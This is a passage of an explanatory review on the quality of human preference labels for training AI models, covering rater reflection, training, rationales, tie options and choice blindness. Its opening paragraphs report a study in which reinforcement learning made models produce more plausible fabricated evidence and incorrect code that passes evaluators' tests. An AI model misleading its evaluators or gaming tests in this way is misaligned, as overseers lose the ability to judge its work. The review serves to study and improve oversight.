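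After training, the reading model's arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more plausible. Before training, its arguments sometimes began in favour of one answer and ended in favour of the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. People found the trained programming model's tangled code hard to read, so they relied on tests, but incorrect programs could pass every test they wrote.

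The programming result is the less surprising of the two, because a reward for passing two easy tests encourages a model to write programs that pass only easy tests. Wen and colleagues argue that the reward imitates their evaluators well, because its correlation with people's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). The reading results don't depend on that argument. The people whose judgements trained the first reading model had no time limit, so haste in the training labels can't explain why that model became more misleading.

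Haste probably made the evaluators easier to fool. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, and most people can read only a fraction of that in three minutes. The models were also small even for 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about 2026 systems. In a further check, a model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

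### The form of the question

Even a rater with a clear opinion may be unable to record it. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback methods, warns that people who see a single text may rate it too highly because they don't think of better alternatives. Showing two texts helps, but raters struggle to choose when the two seem equally good or have different merits that they can't weigh against each other.

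Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six ways of asking for a judgement. The study dates from 2022 but appeared only in October 2026. Participants judged machine-written news summaries or colour settings for photographs, and a program used their answers to choose what to show next. Depending on the group, they moved sliders, chose from a pair or ranked a longer list. Every format had an "I don't know" option, but only some allowed ties. The analysis covers 360 people, 30 for each combination of format and task, and excludes 275 others whose responses failed quality checks.

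When people had to rank several summaries without ties, they chose "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could rank summaries as equal. There were so few participants that the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to eighteen, and for photographs the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Still, many of those who chose "I don't know" had probably seen a tie that they couldn't report on the form.

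A slider has a similar problem, because its midpoint could mean "average" or "I can't tell". Ou and colleagues found no significant difference between people's use of the midpoint and of "I don't know", and took this as support for earlier work that treats the two as alike. The evidence for that conclusion over its opposite is weak, with a Bayes factor of 0.64, where 1 is neutral. They also found that people declared more ties when ranking a list than when comparing a pair, partly because a list of four items contains six pairs that could be tied.

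The study didn't include a forced choice between two options, though reward models are often trained on labels collected that way. A rater who sees no difference must still pick one, which adds noise if the pick is random and bias if it depends on something easy to see, such as length. A tie option would let the developer set those labels aside. The study can't show that any form produces more accurate labels, because there is no correct answer to which colours a person likes.

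### The rater's state of mind

A rater's mood and working conditions might also affect the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) starts from reports about content moderators, who view violent material quickly, for low pay and with little support. Preference raters may work for the same contractors, move between the two kinds of job, or see prompts about abuse and self-harm themselves. The paper's hypothesis is that sustained distress makes raters favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice.

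The paper describes the effect on the labels with a simple formula:

observed preference = undisturbed preference + f × δ

Let f be the share of labels that raters give while distressed, and δ be how much distress changes their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer. If 20% of labels come from distressed raters and distress adds 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. That would widen the gap between the two answers' reward scores by 0.12. These figures are illustrative.

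This shift would bias the judgements rather than add random noise, and shared working conditions would make it harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a method for auditing whether raters increasingly prefer validating answers as their exposure to distressing material grows, but do not claim to have shown that this happens. The direct test would use rating companies' private records. Labels that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would weaken the hypothesis. Tiredness could produce a similar drift, so a convincing test would also need to compare raters who had worked equally long on distressing and on neutral material.

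The public version of the audit examines only AI models' answers. It uses 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and ambiguous safety questions, and measures how early and how strongly each answer validates the user. The hypothesis predicts unusually strong validation in answers about distress and none in answers to factual questions. The paper contrasts this with a model that has learned to be equally warm about everything. That is a weak alternative, because a developer who wanted a considerate assistant would also make it warmer about distress than about factual questions.

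The planned pilot only compares three versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose preference labels came partly from GPT-4o, and checks whether the measures are reliable. Even a clear positive result would not show whether distress affects human raters.

### What more thought could correct

Thinking for longer can help only if the rater already has the information needed to judge correctly, either on the screen or in memory. A rater comparing the two answers about rent can ignore the headings and redo the calculation. A rater can also resist much of the influence of length, confident tone and first impressions by asking what the extra paragraphs add or checking each claim separately from the style.

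The reading task in Wen and colleagues' experiment belongs mostly in this group. The correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit, so a reader with enough time could find the evidence against a false argument. The evaluators needed time to read as well as to think. The programming task is a mixed case, because more time allows more tests, but it takes skill to think of the unusual input that makes a program fail.

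Reflection is less likely to correct the misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. A worker who has never learned the relevant fact, and can't look it up, may spend another ten minutes on the two answers and only become surer of the one that argues better. Whether reflection reduces a preference for answers that agree with the user depends on the reason for that preference. A rater who enjoys hearing a familiar opinion might notice this on reflection, while one who shares the user's mistake will probably find more reasons to believe it.

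More thought or knowledge won't help a rater record a tie on a form that doesn't allow one, and a distressed rater may need a break more than another question. To study the other influences, an experiment could give some raters more time and others a reliable source to consult. If labels improved only among the raters given the source, those raters had lacked knowledge.

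## Does being made to think longer improve people's judgements?

Making people wait before answering does little to improve their answers. Asking them to write down their reasons helps somewhat, and warning them about particular kinds of error helps more, at least on puzzles with a right answer. On matters of taste, giving reasons can move people's judgements further from expert opinion. Most of this evidence comes from psychology experiments, and the rest comes from people who label web pages for pay.

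### The cognitive reflection test

A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs x pounds, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 pence. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20.

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the cognitive reflection test, which consists of three such puzzles. In another of them, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. (The answer is five minutes, not 100.) The score is meant to measure how able or inclined a person is to question the first answer that comes to mind. The puzzles also require some arithmetic, so a person who doubted the 10 pence answer but couldn't work out the right price would score badly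 too.

The test only measures how reflective someone already is, whereas a reflection step is meant to make them reflect more. A developer could hire only raters with high scores, but that wouldn't change how those raters judge. Some researchers have tried using the test to put people in a reflective frame of mind, but *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) describes the effects as unreliable. Such puzzles are more useful for checking whether a reflection step works. Researchers can randomly assign people to do the step or skip it, then compare their scores on the puzzles.

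### Waiting, explaining and training

Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, compared many techniques at once. They assigned 3,667 people in the UK to 18 groups and gave everyone five multiple-choice questions, three from Frederick's test and two others with a tempting wrong answer. One of these stated that all living things need water and that roses need water, and asked whether it follows that roses are living things. (It doesn't, although they are.)

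The table's effect size, d, is the difference between a group's average score and the average for people who used no technique, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate.

| Technique | Correct answers out of five | Effect size (d) | Median time for the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two control groups) | 2.2 | – | 458 and 584 seconds |
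| Forced 10-second wait per question | 2.2 | −0.01 | 466 seconds |
| Forced 20-second wait per question | 2.3 | 0.02 | 500 seconds |
| Instruction to rely on reason, not emotion | 2.3 | 0.01 | 497 seconds |
| Payment of £0.20 per correct answer | 2.5 | 0.18 | 478 seconds |
| Written explanation of each answer | 2.5 | 0.19 | 760 seconds |
| Short training on typical errors | 2.7 | 0.31 | 569 seconds |
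| Long training on typical errors | 3.2 | 0.58 | 800 seconds |

An enforced delay might work by giving people time to notice that their first answer is wrong. The control groups already took about 18 seconds per question, though, so a 10-second wait rarely delayed anyone. A 20-second wait raised the typical time to 28 seconds, but scores still barely changed. A 20-second delay had also failed in a 2020 experiment by Isler and colleagues with 1,748 people. Participants in that experiment could ignore the instruction to wait, and 45% did so at least once. In the later experiment nobody could answer early, so disobedience can't explain why the delay failed there.

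Rushing people, however, did lower their scores. A 10-second limit had an effect of −0.38 and a 5-second limit −0.46, even though many participants went over the limit. People who already have enough time don't seem to use extra seconds to check their work. Much longer delays may help by letting anger fade. Isler and Yilmaz cite an experiment in which people could reject an unfair split of money, leaving both sides with nothing, and were less likely to do so after a 15-minute delay.

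People who write an explanation, unlike those who only wait, have to retrace how they reached the answer and may notice a missing step. They may also expect someone to read what they write. In the 2020 experiment, writing an explanation had an effect of 0.47 compared with doing no extra task, more than twice the 0.19 in the later experiment. Differences between the puzzles may explain some of this gap. The earlier set relied more on careful reading and less on arithmetic. One question, for example, asked what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second (the answer is second). Writing an explanation makes people reread the question, but it doesn't give them maths skills they lack. It also raised the time spent on the puzzles from 75 seconds to 250 in the first experiment and from about 90 to 389 in the second.

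Training on typical errors starts with three trick questions. One is "How many of each animal did Moses take on the ark?" (The answer is none, because the ark was Noah's.) Another is whether a man who enjoys programming, drawn at random from 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, is more likely to be a lawyer or an engineer. The third is whether sharks or horses kill more people. Participants in the short version are given the correct answers, while those in the long version also get an explanation of each error and write four sentences about what they have learned. In both versions, every question in the test afterwards comes with a reminder to pause and reconsider. Isler and colleagues found an effect of 0.52 for the long version, and adding written explanations gave no clear further benefit.

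In the later experiment, long training greatly reduced tempting wrong answers, such as 10 pence (d = 0.66), but not other mistakes, such as 9 pence. Written explanations slightly reduced the other mistakes (d = 0.18), but their effect on the tempting ones was too small to distinguish from chance. Training may therefore be better suited to reducing bias, since most people share the tempting error, and explanation to reducing noise, since the other mistakes are scattered. The evidence for explanation is weak, because one small effect among so many comparisons could easily be due to chance.

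The test also favoured the training, because every question had a tempting wrong answer and distrusting the obvious answer always helped. A rater who has learned that headings can hide mistakes might start marking down well-organised answers that are correct, and this experiment could not have detected such overcorrection. Participants were also tested straight after the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts through a week of rating.

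People's own reports are a poor guide to whether any of these techniques worked. Those told to rely on reason reported relying on it much more than the control groups did (d = 0.93), but they answered no more questions correctly. A developer who asks raters whether they thought carefully may only learn that they remember the instructions.

### Considering the opposite, expecting questions and answering first

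Puzzles test whether people can catch a mistake, but raters also have opinions to defend. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had people with firm views on the death penalty read about two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting each side. Without special instructions, participants found the study that supported their own side more convincing and became more extreme in their views. Telling participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't prevent this. The bias disappeared in another group, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same study in the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

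Both instructions were meant to make people more objective, but only one gave them a specific way to do it. Most people already think they are being objective, so asking them to be objective changes nothing. A rater who shares a user's political views could use the same technique by asking whether the answer's argument would seem as good if it led to the opposite conclusion.

Expecting to explain a judgement to someone else can also encourage care, depending on the audience and the timing. In their research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, has unknown views, and cares about both accuracy and how they reached their decision. If people know what the audience thinks, they tend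 to move towards its view. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they said.

When researchers check raters' work against their own labels, as OpenAI did in its summarisation project, raters who know that they must match those labels have a reason to guess what the researchers would say. Their agreement with the researchers may then rise without their reading the answers any more carefully.

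Another technique is to make people commit to their own answer before they see someone else's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with advice from a simulated AI. About 200 people had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion straight away, with an explanation. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait for the suggestion to appear, or click to see it. The researchers call these designs cognitive forcing because they interrupt the habit of accepting advice without thinking.

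People in the forcing designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received advice with an explanation, though they still followed some. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a developer who picked the design that raters liked best might pick the least effective one. The same approach can be applied to the earlier rent question. A rater who works out the doubling time before reading either answer has their own figure to compare with the 33 years stated confidently in answer B.

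### When the first answer is already right

In a two-response study, each participant answers quickly and then has time to reconsider. Comparing the two answers can exaggerate what reflection adds.

Isler and Yilmaz included two groups of this kind. Participants had five seconds to give a first answer, then saw it again and had to wait ten seconds before confirming or changing it. In the standard version, they averaged 1.6 correct answers out of five the first time and 2.1 the second, an effect of 0.51. The control groups, who answered once and at their own pace, averaged 2.2, so the second answers only made up for the damage that rushing had done to the first.

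The number of correct answers on the first attempt was more than three-quarters of the number on the second. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast Logic?*, found more directly that people who end up with the correct answer have often given it at the start. For them, the second stage only confirms their first answer, so a reflection step takes time without changing the label. It can only improve the answers of people who were wrong at first and can find the right answer on their own.

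However, a correct first answer does not always show good intuition. Some were probably lucky guesses, since random clicking would score 1.75 on average across the five questions, three of which had four options and two of which had two. The first answers weren't very quick either, with the typical one taking nine seconds and participants meeting the five-second limit only 24% of the time.

Recording a first answer may also weaken the reflection that follows. Participants in the second group, who had to both wait and explain their final answers in writing, averaged 2.2 correct answers. People who wrote explanations without first committing to an answer averaged 2.5. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and the researchers didn't set out to test it. But if it is real, an experiment that collects both a first and a considered judgement from every rater will underestimate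 how much a reflection step helps raters who go straight to the considered one. It is safer to give the reflection step to some raters and compare them with others who never had it.

### When giving reasons makes judgements worse

Many preferences, unlike puzzles, have no correct answer that a person can check. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam gave ratings that agreed less with the experts' than those of students who just tasted and rated.

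A second experiment involved 243 students choosing college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every feature of every course. Both kinds of thinking led to choices further from expert opinion, apparently in different ways. Analysing reasons can lead people to rely on the wrong criteria, whereas evaluating every feature can make the options seem more alike. The second effect matters for checklists, since a rater who works through ten criteria might score a good answer and a mediocre one almost the same because each has something in its favour.

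The jam result likely occurred because people can't always tell what causes their preferences. When asked for reasons, they look for features that are noticeable and easy to name, such as how chunky the jam is, and adjust their rating to fit. These features sound sensible but may have had little to do with the original feeling. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, two psychologists who made a teaching video about the experiment, describe how looking inward can produce mistaken explanations after the fact.

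It is less clear that the students who gave reasons were wrong. Experts may value qualities that students don't care about, and a student who moves away from expert opinion may be getting closer to their own taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a change of attitude doesn't prove harm and that the new attitude might even be better informed and less impulsive. They therefore measured participants' satisfaction with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had thought about their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. That result is harder to attribute to a difference between experts and students, though it still concerns a matter of taste in which features are hard to put into words.

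Later experiments on giving reasons have had mixed results. Isler and Yilmaz list studies in which written justification improved decisions about health and shopping, others in which it did nothing or worked only on certain tasks, and several in which it did harm. Isler and colleagues add that harm is most likely when people have a motive to reach a particular conclusion. Asking them for reasons can then lead them to defend that conclusion. A rater who picked the longer rent answer on sight can truthfully write that it is "clearer and more thorough" without checking the figure. The written reason makes the label look considered, and may make the rater more reluctant to change it.

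The order therefore matters, because evidence that raters must gather before they choose can still affect the choice, whereas an explanation written afterwards may only describe it. In the puzzle experiments, people typed the explanation and the answer on the same screen and submitted them together, so they could change their answer if the explanation didn't work.

### Asking labellers for evidence

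Labelling data is closer to a rater's work than solving puzzles or tasting jam. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, how relevant web pages were to a search. In the standard version, workers only chose a point on a four-point scale. In the other, they also had to support their choice with a rationale, two or three sentences copied from the page. For each version, the researchers collected five judgements on each of the same 700 pages. They then reduced the judgements to "relevant" or "not relevant" and compared them with existing labels from TREC, a long-running American programme for evaluating search systems.

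| Measure | Judgement only | Judgement and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Single worker correct | 65% | 80% |
| Combined verdict of five workers correct | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Pay per page | $0.05 | $0.05 |

The researchers ignored the content of the rationales in calculating these figures, so the improvement came from the requirement to supply one. The gain was largest for single judgements, because combining five workers' verdicts already removes many errors. In a separate analysis, a simple majority vote of three workers who gave rationales was right almost 90% of the time, compared with 86% for the combined verdict of five who did not. The 15-point gain for single judgements would be very valuable to a developer with only one label per item, as in most of OpenAI's summarisation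 data.

Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile, though. A kappa of 0.61 on a two-way choice means that two workers gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. But *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for the same data, single workers were right 65% of the time and an ordinary majority of five was right 84% of the time. At those rates, two workers could have agreed on at most about 72% of pages. The figures for the rationale version have the same problem. All the measures favour rationales, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

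The small increase in time applies only to experienced workers, who had completed at least 20 tasks. They made up 8% of the workforce and produced about half the judgements. Their times started high in both versions and fell more slowly when the task required a rationale. An older study of film reviews, which Kutlu and colleagues discuss, found that marking rationales doubled the time careful annotators needed. Those annotators had to highlight several passages in each review, whereas the web workers needed only one extract, which they might already have found while deciding.

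It is also uncertain whether the extra accuracy came from thinking harder. Inventing a plausible rationale for a random click takes about as much work as doing the job properly, so requiring a rationale removes the incentive to cheat. Kutlu and colleagues also point out that because both versions paid the same, some workers may have avoided or abandoned the one that looked slower. If the careless ones left, accuracy would rise even if nobody who stayed thought any differently. In the data that remained after some was later lost, accuracy rose from 63% to 78.5% among experienced workers and from 61.5% to 74.7% among the rest. A change in the mix of experience is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but a change in the proportion of conscientious workers still could. A developer with a small, screened team has fewer careless workers to deter, and might gain less.

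Rationales can also reveal mistakes afterwards. One worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but quoted a passage about dogs that needed a new home. A reviewer corrected the label. Attempts to automate such checks have had mixed results. When McDonnell and colleagues discarded judgements whose rationales shared little text with other workers', the accuracy of the combined verdict rose from 92% to 96%. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) used the rationale task to collect about 25,000 new judgements, and the same kind of filtering lowered accuracy.

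A quotation is also better evidence of what a text contains than of what it lacks. One passage about dog adoption is enough to show that a page is relevant, but a passage about pigs doesn't prove that the rest of the page never mentions dogs. Similarly, a rater comparing two chatbot answers can quote B's wrong division to prove that B contains a mistake, but no quotation can prove that A has none.

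### The conditions for reflection to help

Three conditions separate most of the successes from the failures. The first is that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the person's feelings. The puzzles have one, and so, less strictly, does the question of whether a page is about dog adoption. The right rating for a jam or a poster depends partly on how the person feels about it, and analysing that feeling can distort it.

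The person must also know enough to work out the answer, or be able to look it up. Everything a labeller needed was on the web page, and they had to go back to it to find the required quotation. In the bat-and-ball problem, an adult who can set up the equation only needs a reason to do so, but someone who can't may reject 10 pence and then choose another wrong answer, such as 9 pence.

Finally, reflection works best when the first answer is a known kind of error and the reflection step targets that error. Encouraging people to reason or be objective didn't help in the puzzle and death-penalty experiments, but training them on typical errors and having them imagine the opposite result did. For the rent question, "Have you considered your answer carefully?" is a general prompt, while "Does the calculation include growth on earlier increases?" targets the specific error. Somebody has to know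 about the error before they can write the second prompt.

No experiment here varied all three conditions on the same task, so the conditions are an interpretation of the pattern across very different studies. They are also hard to meet fully, since a pair of chatbot answers may meet them in some respects but not others.

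## What happens when raters of AI outputs are asked to reflect?

The most direct test would randomly assign some raters to reflect before choosing between two AI answers while others chose as usual. A search of recent preprints found no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest studies suggest that a guided conversation helps a model predict one person's judgements, that training and wording can change what raters choose, and that reasons written after a choice are a poor check on it.

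Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, that decades of research on biased judgement have "rarely been applied to open-ended natural language evaluation".

The missing experiment would need a control group because raters change their labels even without reflecting. A 35% change rate after reflection would look like a large effect, but the returning participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat 32% of their choices with no reflection step. The pairs would also need known correct answers, since raters can change a right label to a wrong one.

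*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded people's reading as they compared two answers. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the answers at least twice was more common among raters who disagreed. Both habits take extra effort, so effort alone doesn't predict agreement. The second result may arise because answers of similar quality make people both hesitate and disagree. Because the study only observed raters, it can't replace a trial of whether telling them to re-read improves their labels.

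A reflection step can also change labels through the information it contains. In an experiment for *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), researchers influenced participants' beliefs about what a self-driving car could do, then showed them 15 pairs of driving videos. These beliefs affected which driving they preferred. If a deliberation prompt tells raters something new about the AI system, their labels may change because of that information rather than because they thought harder.

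### A guided dialogue before judging

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that interviews a person about how an AI agent should behave and then judges new behaviour on that person's behalf. The interviewer and the judge are both language models (GPT-3.5 in the studies). The interview has four steps:

1. The person names a value, such as respectfulness. The system groups recordings of an agent's behaviour by similarity and shows a typical one from each group. The person explains why the agent was or wasn't respectful.
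2. The language model suggests which features the person seems to be relying on, and some others they could consider. The person explains which of these matter to them and why.
3. If this changes the person's mind, they go back to the examples and explain them again. Blair and colleagues call this the preference construction loop. It is meant for people whose preferences are still forming, like the constructed preferences that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.
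4. Once the person's view is settled, the language model predicts their verdicts on new examples, and the system asks about the one it is least sure of. It measures uncertainty as 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts. A 52–48 split gives 0.96 and a 95–5 split gives 0.10. Each explanation joins the conversation, and the questions continue until the uncertainty is low.

The result is a personal reward model, built without training any weights. The language model reads the whole conversation before each new judgment. To save time, the studies allowed only one pass through each loop.

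In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent that gathered apples on a small grid behaved respectfully towards other agents, each of which owned an orchard. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger when it couldn't avoid harming someone. After the dialogue, every participant labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers compared the reward model's labels with the participant's own on 20 scenarios that the model hadn't been given. The baseline was a similar system that used people's explanations of examples but had no reflective dialogue.

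| | Apple gathering | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Average length of dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Participants who entered the preference construction loop | 7 | 1 |
| Accuracy with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy of the baseline | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy of a small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |

The accuracy figures for apple gathering give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

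The first study's gain of 9 percentage points is fairly secure (p = .002). The second study's gain of 12 points, or two or three more correct predictions out of 20 per person, is less certain. The study had only nine people, the plausible range is 4 to 27 points, and the result is borderline (p = .05).

It is less clear that reflection caused either gain. The same participants supplied the data for both systems, so there was no group of people who hadn't reflected. The text available to the language model certainly differed. With the reflective dialogue, it included the model's guesses about the person's reasoning and the person's replies to them. If someone said they cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, that reply would help the model even if the person had always thought so.

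The second study supports this explanation. Only one of the nine participants went back to revise their explanations, yet the gain was at least as large as in the first study, where a third of participants did. Blair and colleagues conclude that the dialogue improves how people communicate their preferences, whether or not the preferences change.

The interviews point the other way. Several participants in the first study reported that the examples and suggestions had broadened their idea of respect. Since they labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, the baseline may have been working from explanations that no longer matched their views. Some of the gain could therefore come from people really changing their minds. To find out, researchers could have participants label the same scenarios before and after the dialogue. They could also ask a second group neutral follow-up questions,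 which would give the model just as much text without suggesting any new features to consider. (Whether such suggestions steer people is a separate problem.)

The last row of the table bears on whether the dialogue is a good use of a rater's time. In the driving study, participants took about 14 seconds per label, so 30 labels took about seven minutes. A network trained on those labels did better than the 18-minute dialogue. But the network had the advantage of receiving each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers describing who was at risk and other details, and nobody has such a list for a chatbot's answer. In the apple study, where participants agreed less with one another, the dialogue did better than the 30 labels. Blair and colleagues recommend the method for cases where people differ and labels are scarce. They leave aligning language models to future work, so the method still needs to be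 tested on the kind of answers that raters usually compare.

### Showing values, training raters and changing the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues randomly assigned raters to an intervention or a control group. They aimed to bring raters' choices closer to the formula that a learning algorithm assumes, rather than to make the choices wiser.

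Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Participants could sensibly choose between the paths in at least two ways, which can give opposite answers.

Suppose two paths last three moves each and start five moves from the destination. On the first, the vehicle turns away, collects two coins and ends up eight moves from the destination. On the second, it drives straight ahead and ends up two moves away. The first path earns −3 + 2 = −1 points and the second earns −3, so a rater who uses partial return, which counts the points earned on each path, picks the first. The best possible total from the starting point is 50 − 5 = 45. After the second path the vehicle can still reach that total, but after the first it can reach at most −1 + 50 − 8 = 41. A rater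 who uses regret, which measures how far each path falls short of the best possible play, therefore picks the second.

The researchers tried three interventions for each rule. The first displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling participants to use it. The second taught participants to calculate one of these numbers and gave them practice with feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the others were asked which path had better immediate outcomes (partial return) or reflected better decision-making (regret).

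| Intervention | Target rule | Raters (intervention, control) | Did choices move towards the rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Values on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
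| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No clear difference | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | Slightly, but could be chance | Yes |

For the fourth column, the researchers measured how well each rule predicted the raters' choices. For the last column, they checked how often a reward function learned from those choices led to near-optimal play, judging the difference by eye from graphs. The results of the smaller experiments are probably less certain than their p-values suggest. For example, the tests in the training experiment treated 500 choices from ten raters as independent.

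Training in regret worked when people went on to judge the same game but had no clear effect on their choices in a new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because participants had to learn a demanding calculation and then a second set of rules. Those trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in the simpler rule. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained raters' choices in the new game already followed regret fairly closely. The researchers suggest that teaching people to estimate regret by intuition might work better than making them calculate it. A reflection step could similarly tire raters before they reach the labels a developer needs.

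Changing the question is the easiest intervention, but its effects are the least predictable. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. Choices moved only slightly towards that rule, possibly by chance. They moved significantly towards regret, which the researchers hadn't intended.

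These results apply only partly to language models. Developers usually train a chatbot as if each answer were a single step, which largely removes the difference between partial return and regret. The difference could matter in a long conversation, where a clarifying question brings no immediate reward but leads to a better answer later. The experiments also relied on a scoring system that the researchers taught to everyone. Most chatbot answers have no such system, so nobody could show raters the correct values or check their practice calculations. Rewording the question is the easiest of the three methods to copy. A developer could ask half the raters which answer they prefer and the other half which answer would leave the user better informed, but the game experiments don't show how much the two groups' choices would differ.

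### Reasons for choices that raters didn't make

Asking raters to explain their choices seems like a natural way to check those choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when they are explaining a choice they didn't make.

The experiment adapts a method from psychology. In earlier studies, researchers asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, secretly swapped the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

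Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and asked each to compare 20 pairs of short AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of the choices, Wu showed the participant a new page with a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Six of these pages showed the answer the participant had chosen, and the other four showed the one the participant had rejected.

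Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four. The reasons participants gave on unreported swaps were similar in length and timing to those they gave for real choices. Wu then used AI raters to classify the reasons given on all 200 swaps by which answer they described, and checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
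|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer on the page, which they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a general reason that could fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

The second row contains the clearest cases of people inventing reasons. One participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page displayed the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

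Participants clearly defended the wrong answer in 21% of cases, far fewer than the headline figure of 91% might suggest. In another 34.5%, they gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen, perhaps because they had already decided what to write and hardly read the new page. Those reasons may have been good ones. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant said the answer wasn't theirs, so criticizing the displayed answer didn't count. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire after the task, so some may have noticed at the time and decided not to report it.

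Participants' preferences may also have been weak. Their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Wu found that several AI judges were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their preference was weak, and the same may be true of people. The swaps were also harder to notice than they would be on many professional platforms, which keep both answers on the screen while raters write.

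Developers don't normally swap raters' answers, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong. It shows that a plausible reason is compatible with either choice. If a rater clicks B by mistake and the next page asks why B is better, the rater may well explain the mistake instead of correcting it. (Wu tests separately how wrong labels affect a reward model.)

A reviewer could still catch some mistakes by comparing the written reasons with both answers. A reason that describes the rejected answer, as 69 of these did, suggests an error. But a reviewer couldn't check "Good response. I like it", which one of Wu's participants wrote, because it mentions nothing specific in the answer. Developers who want to use reasons as a check should therefore ask raters for a detail or a quotation from the answers, as McDonnell and colleagues did with web pages.

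### Datasets with written justifications

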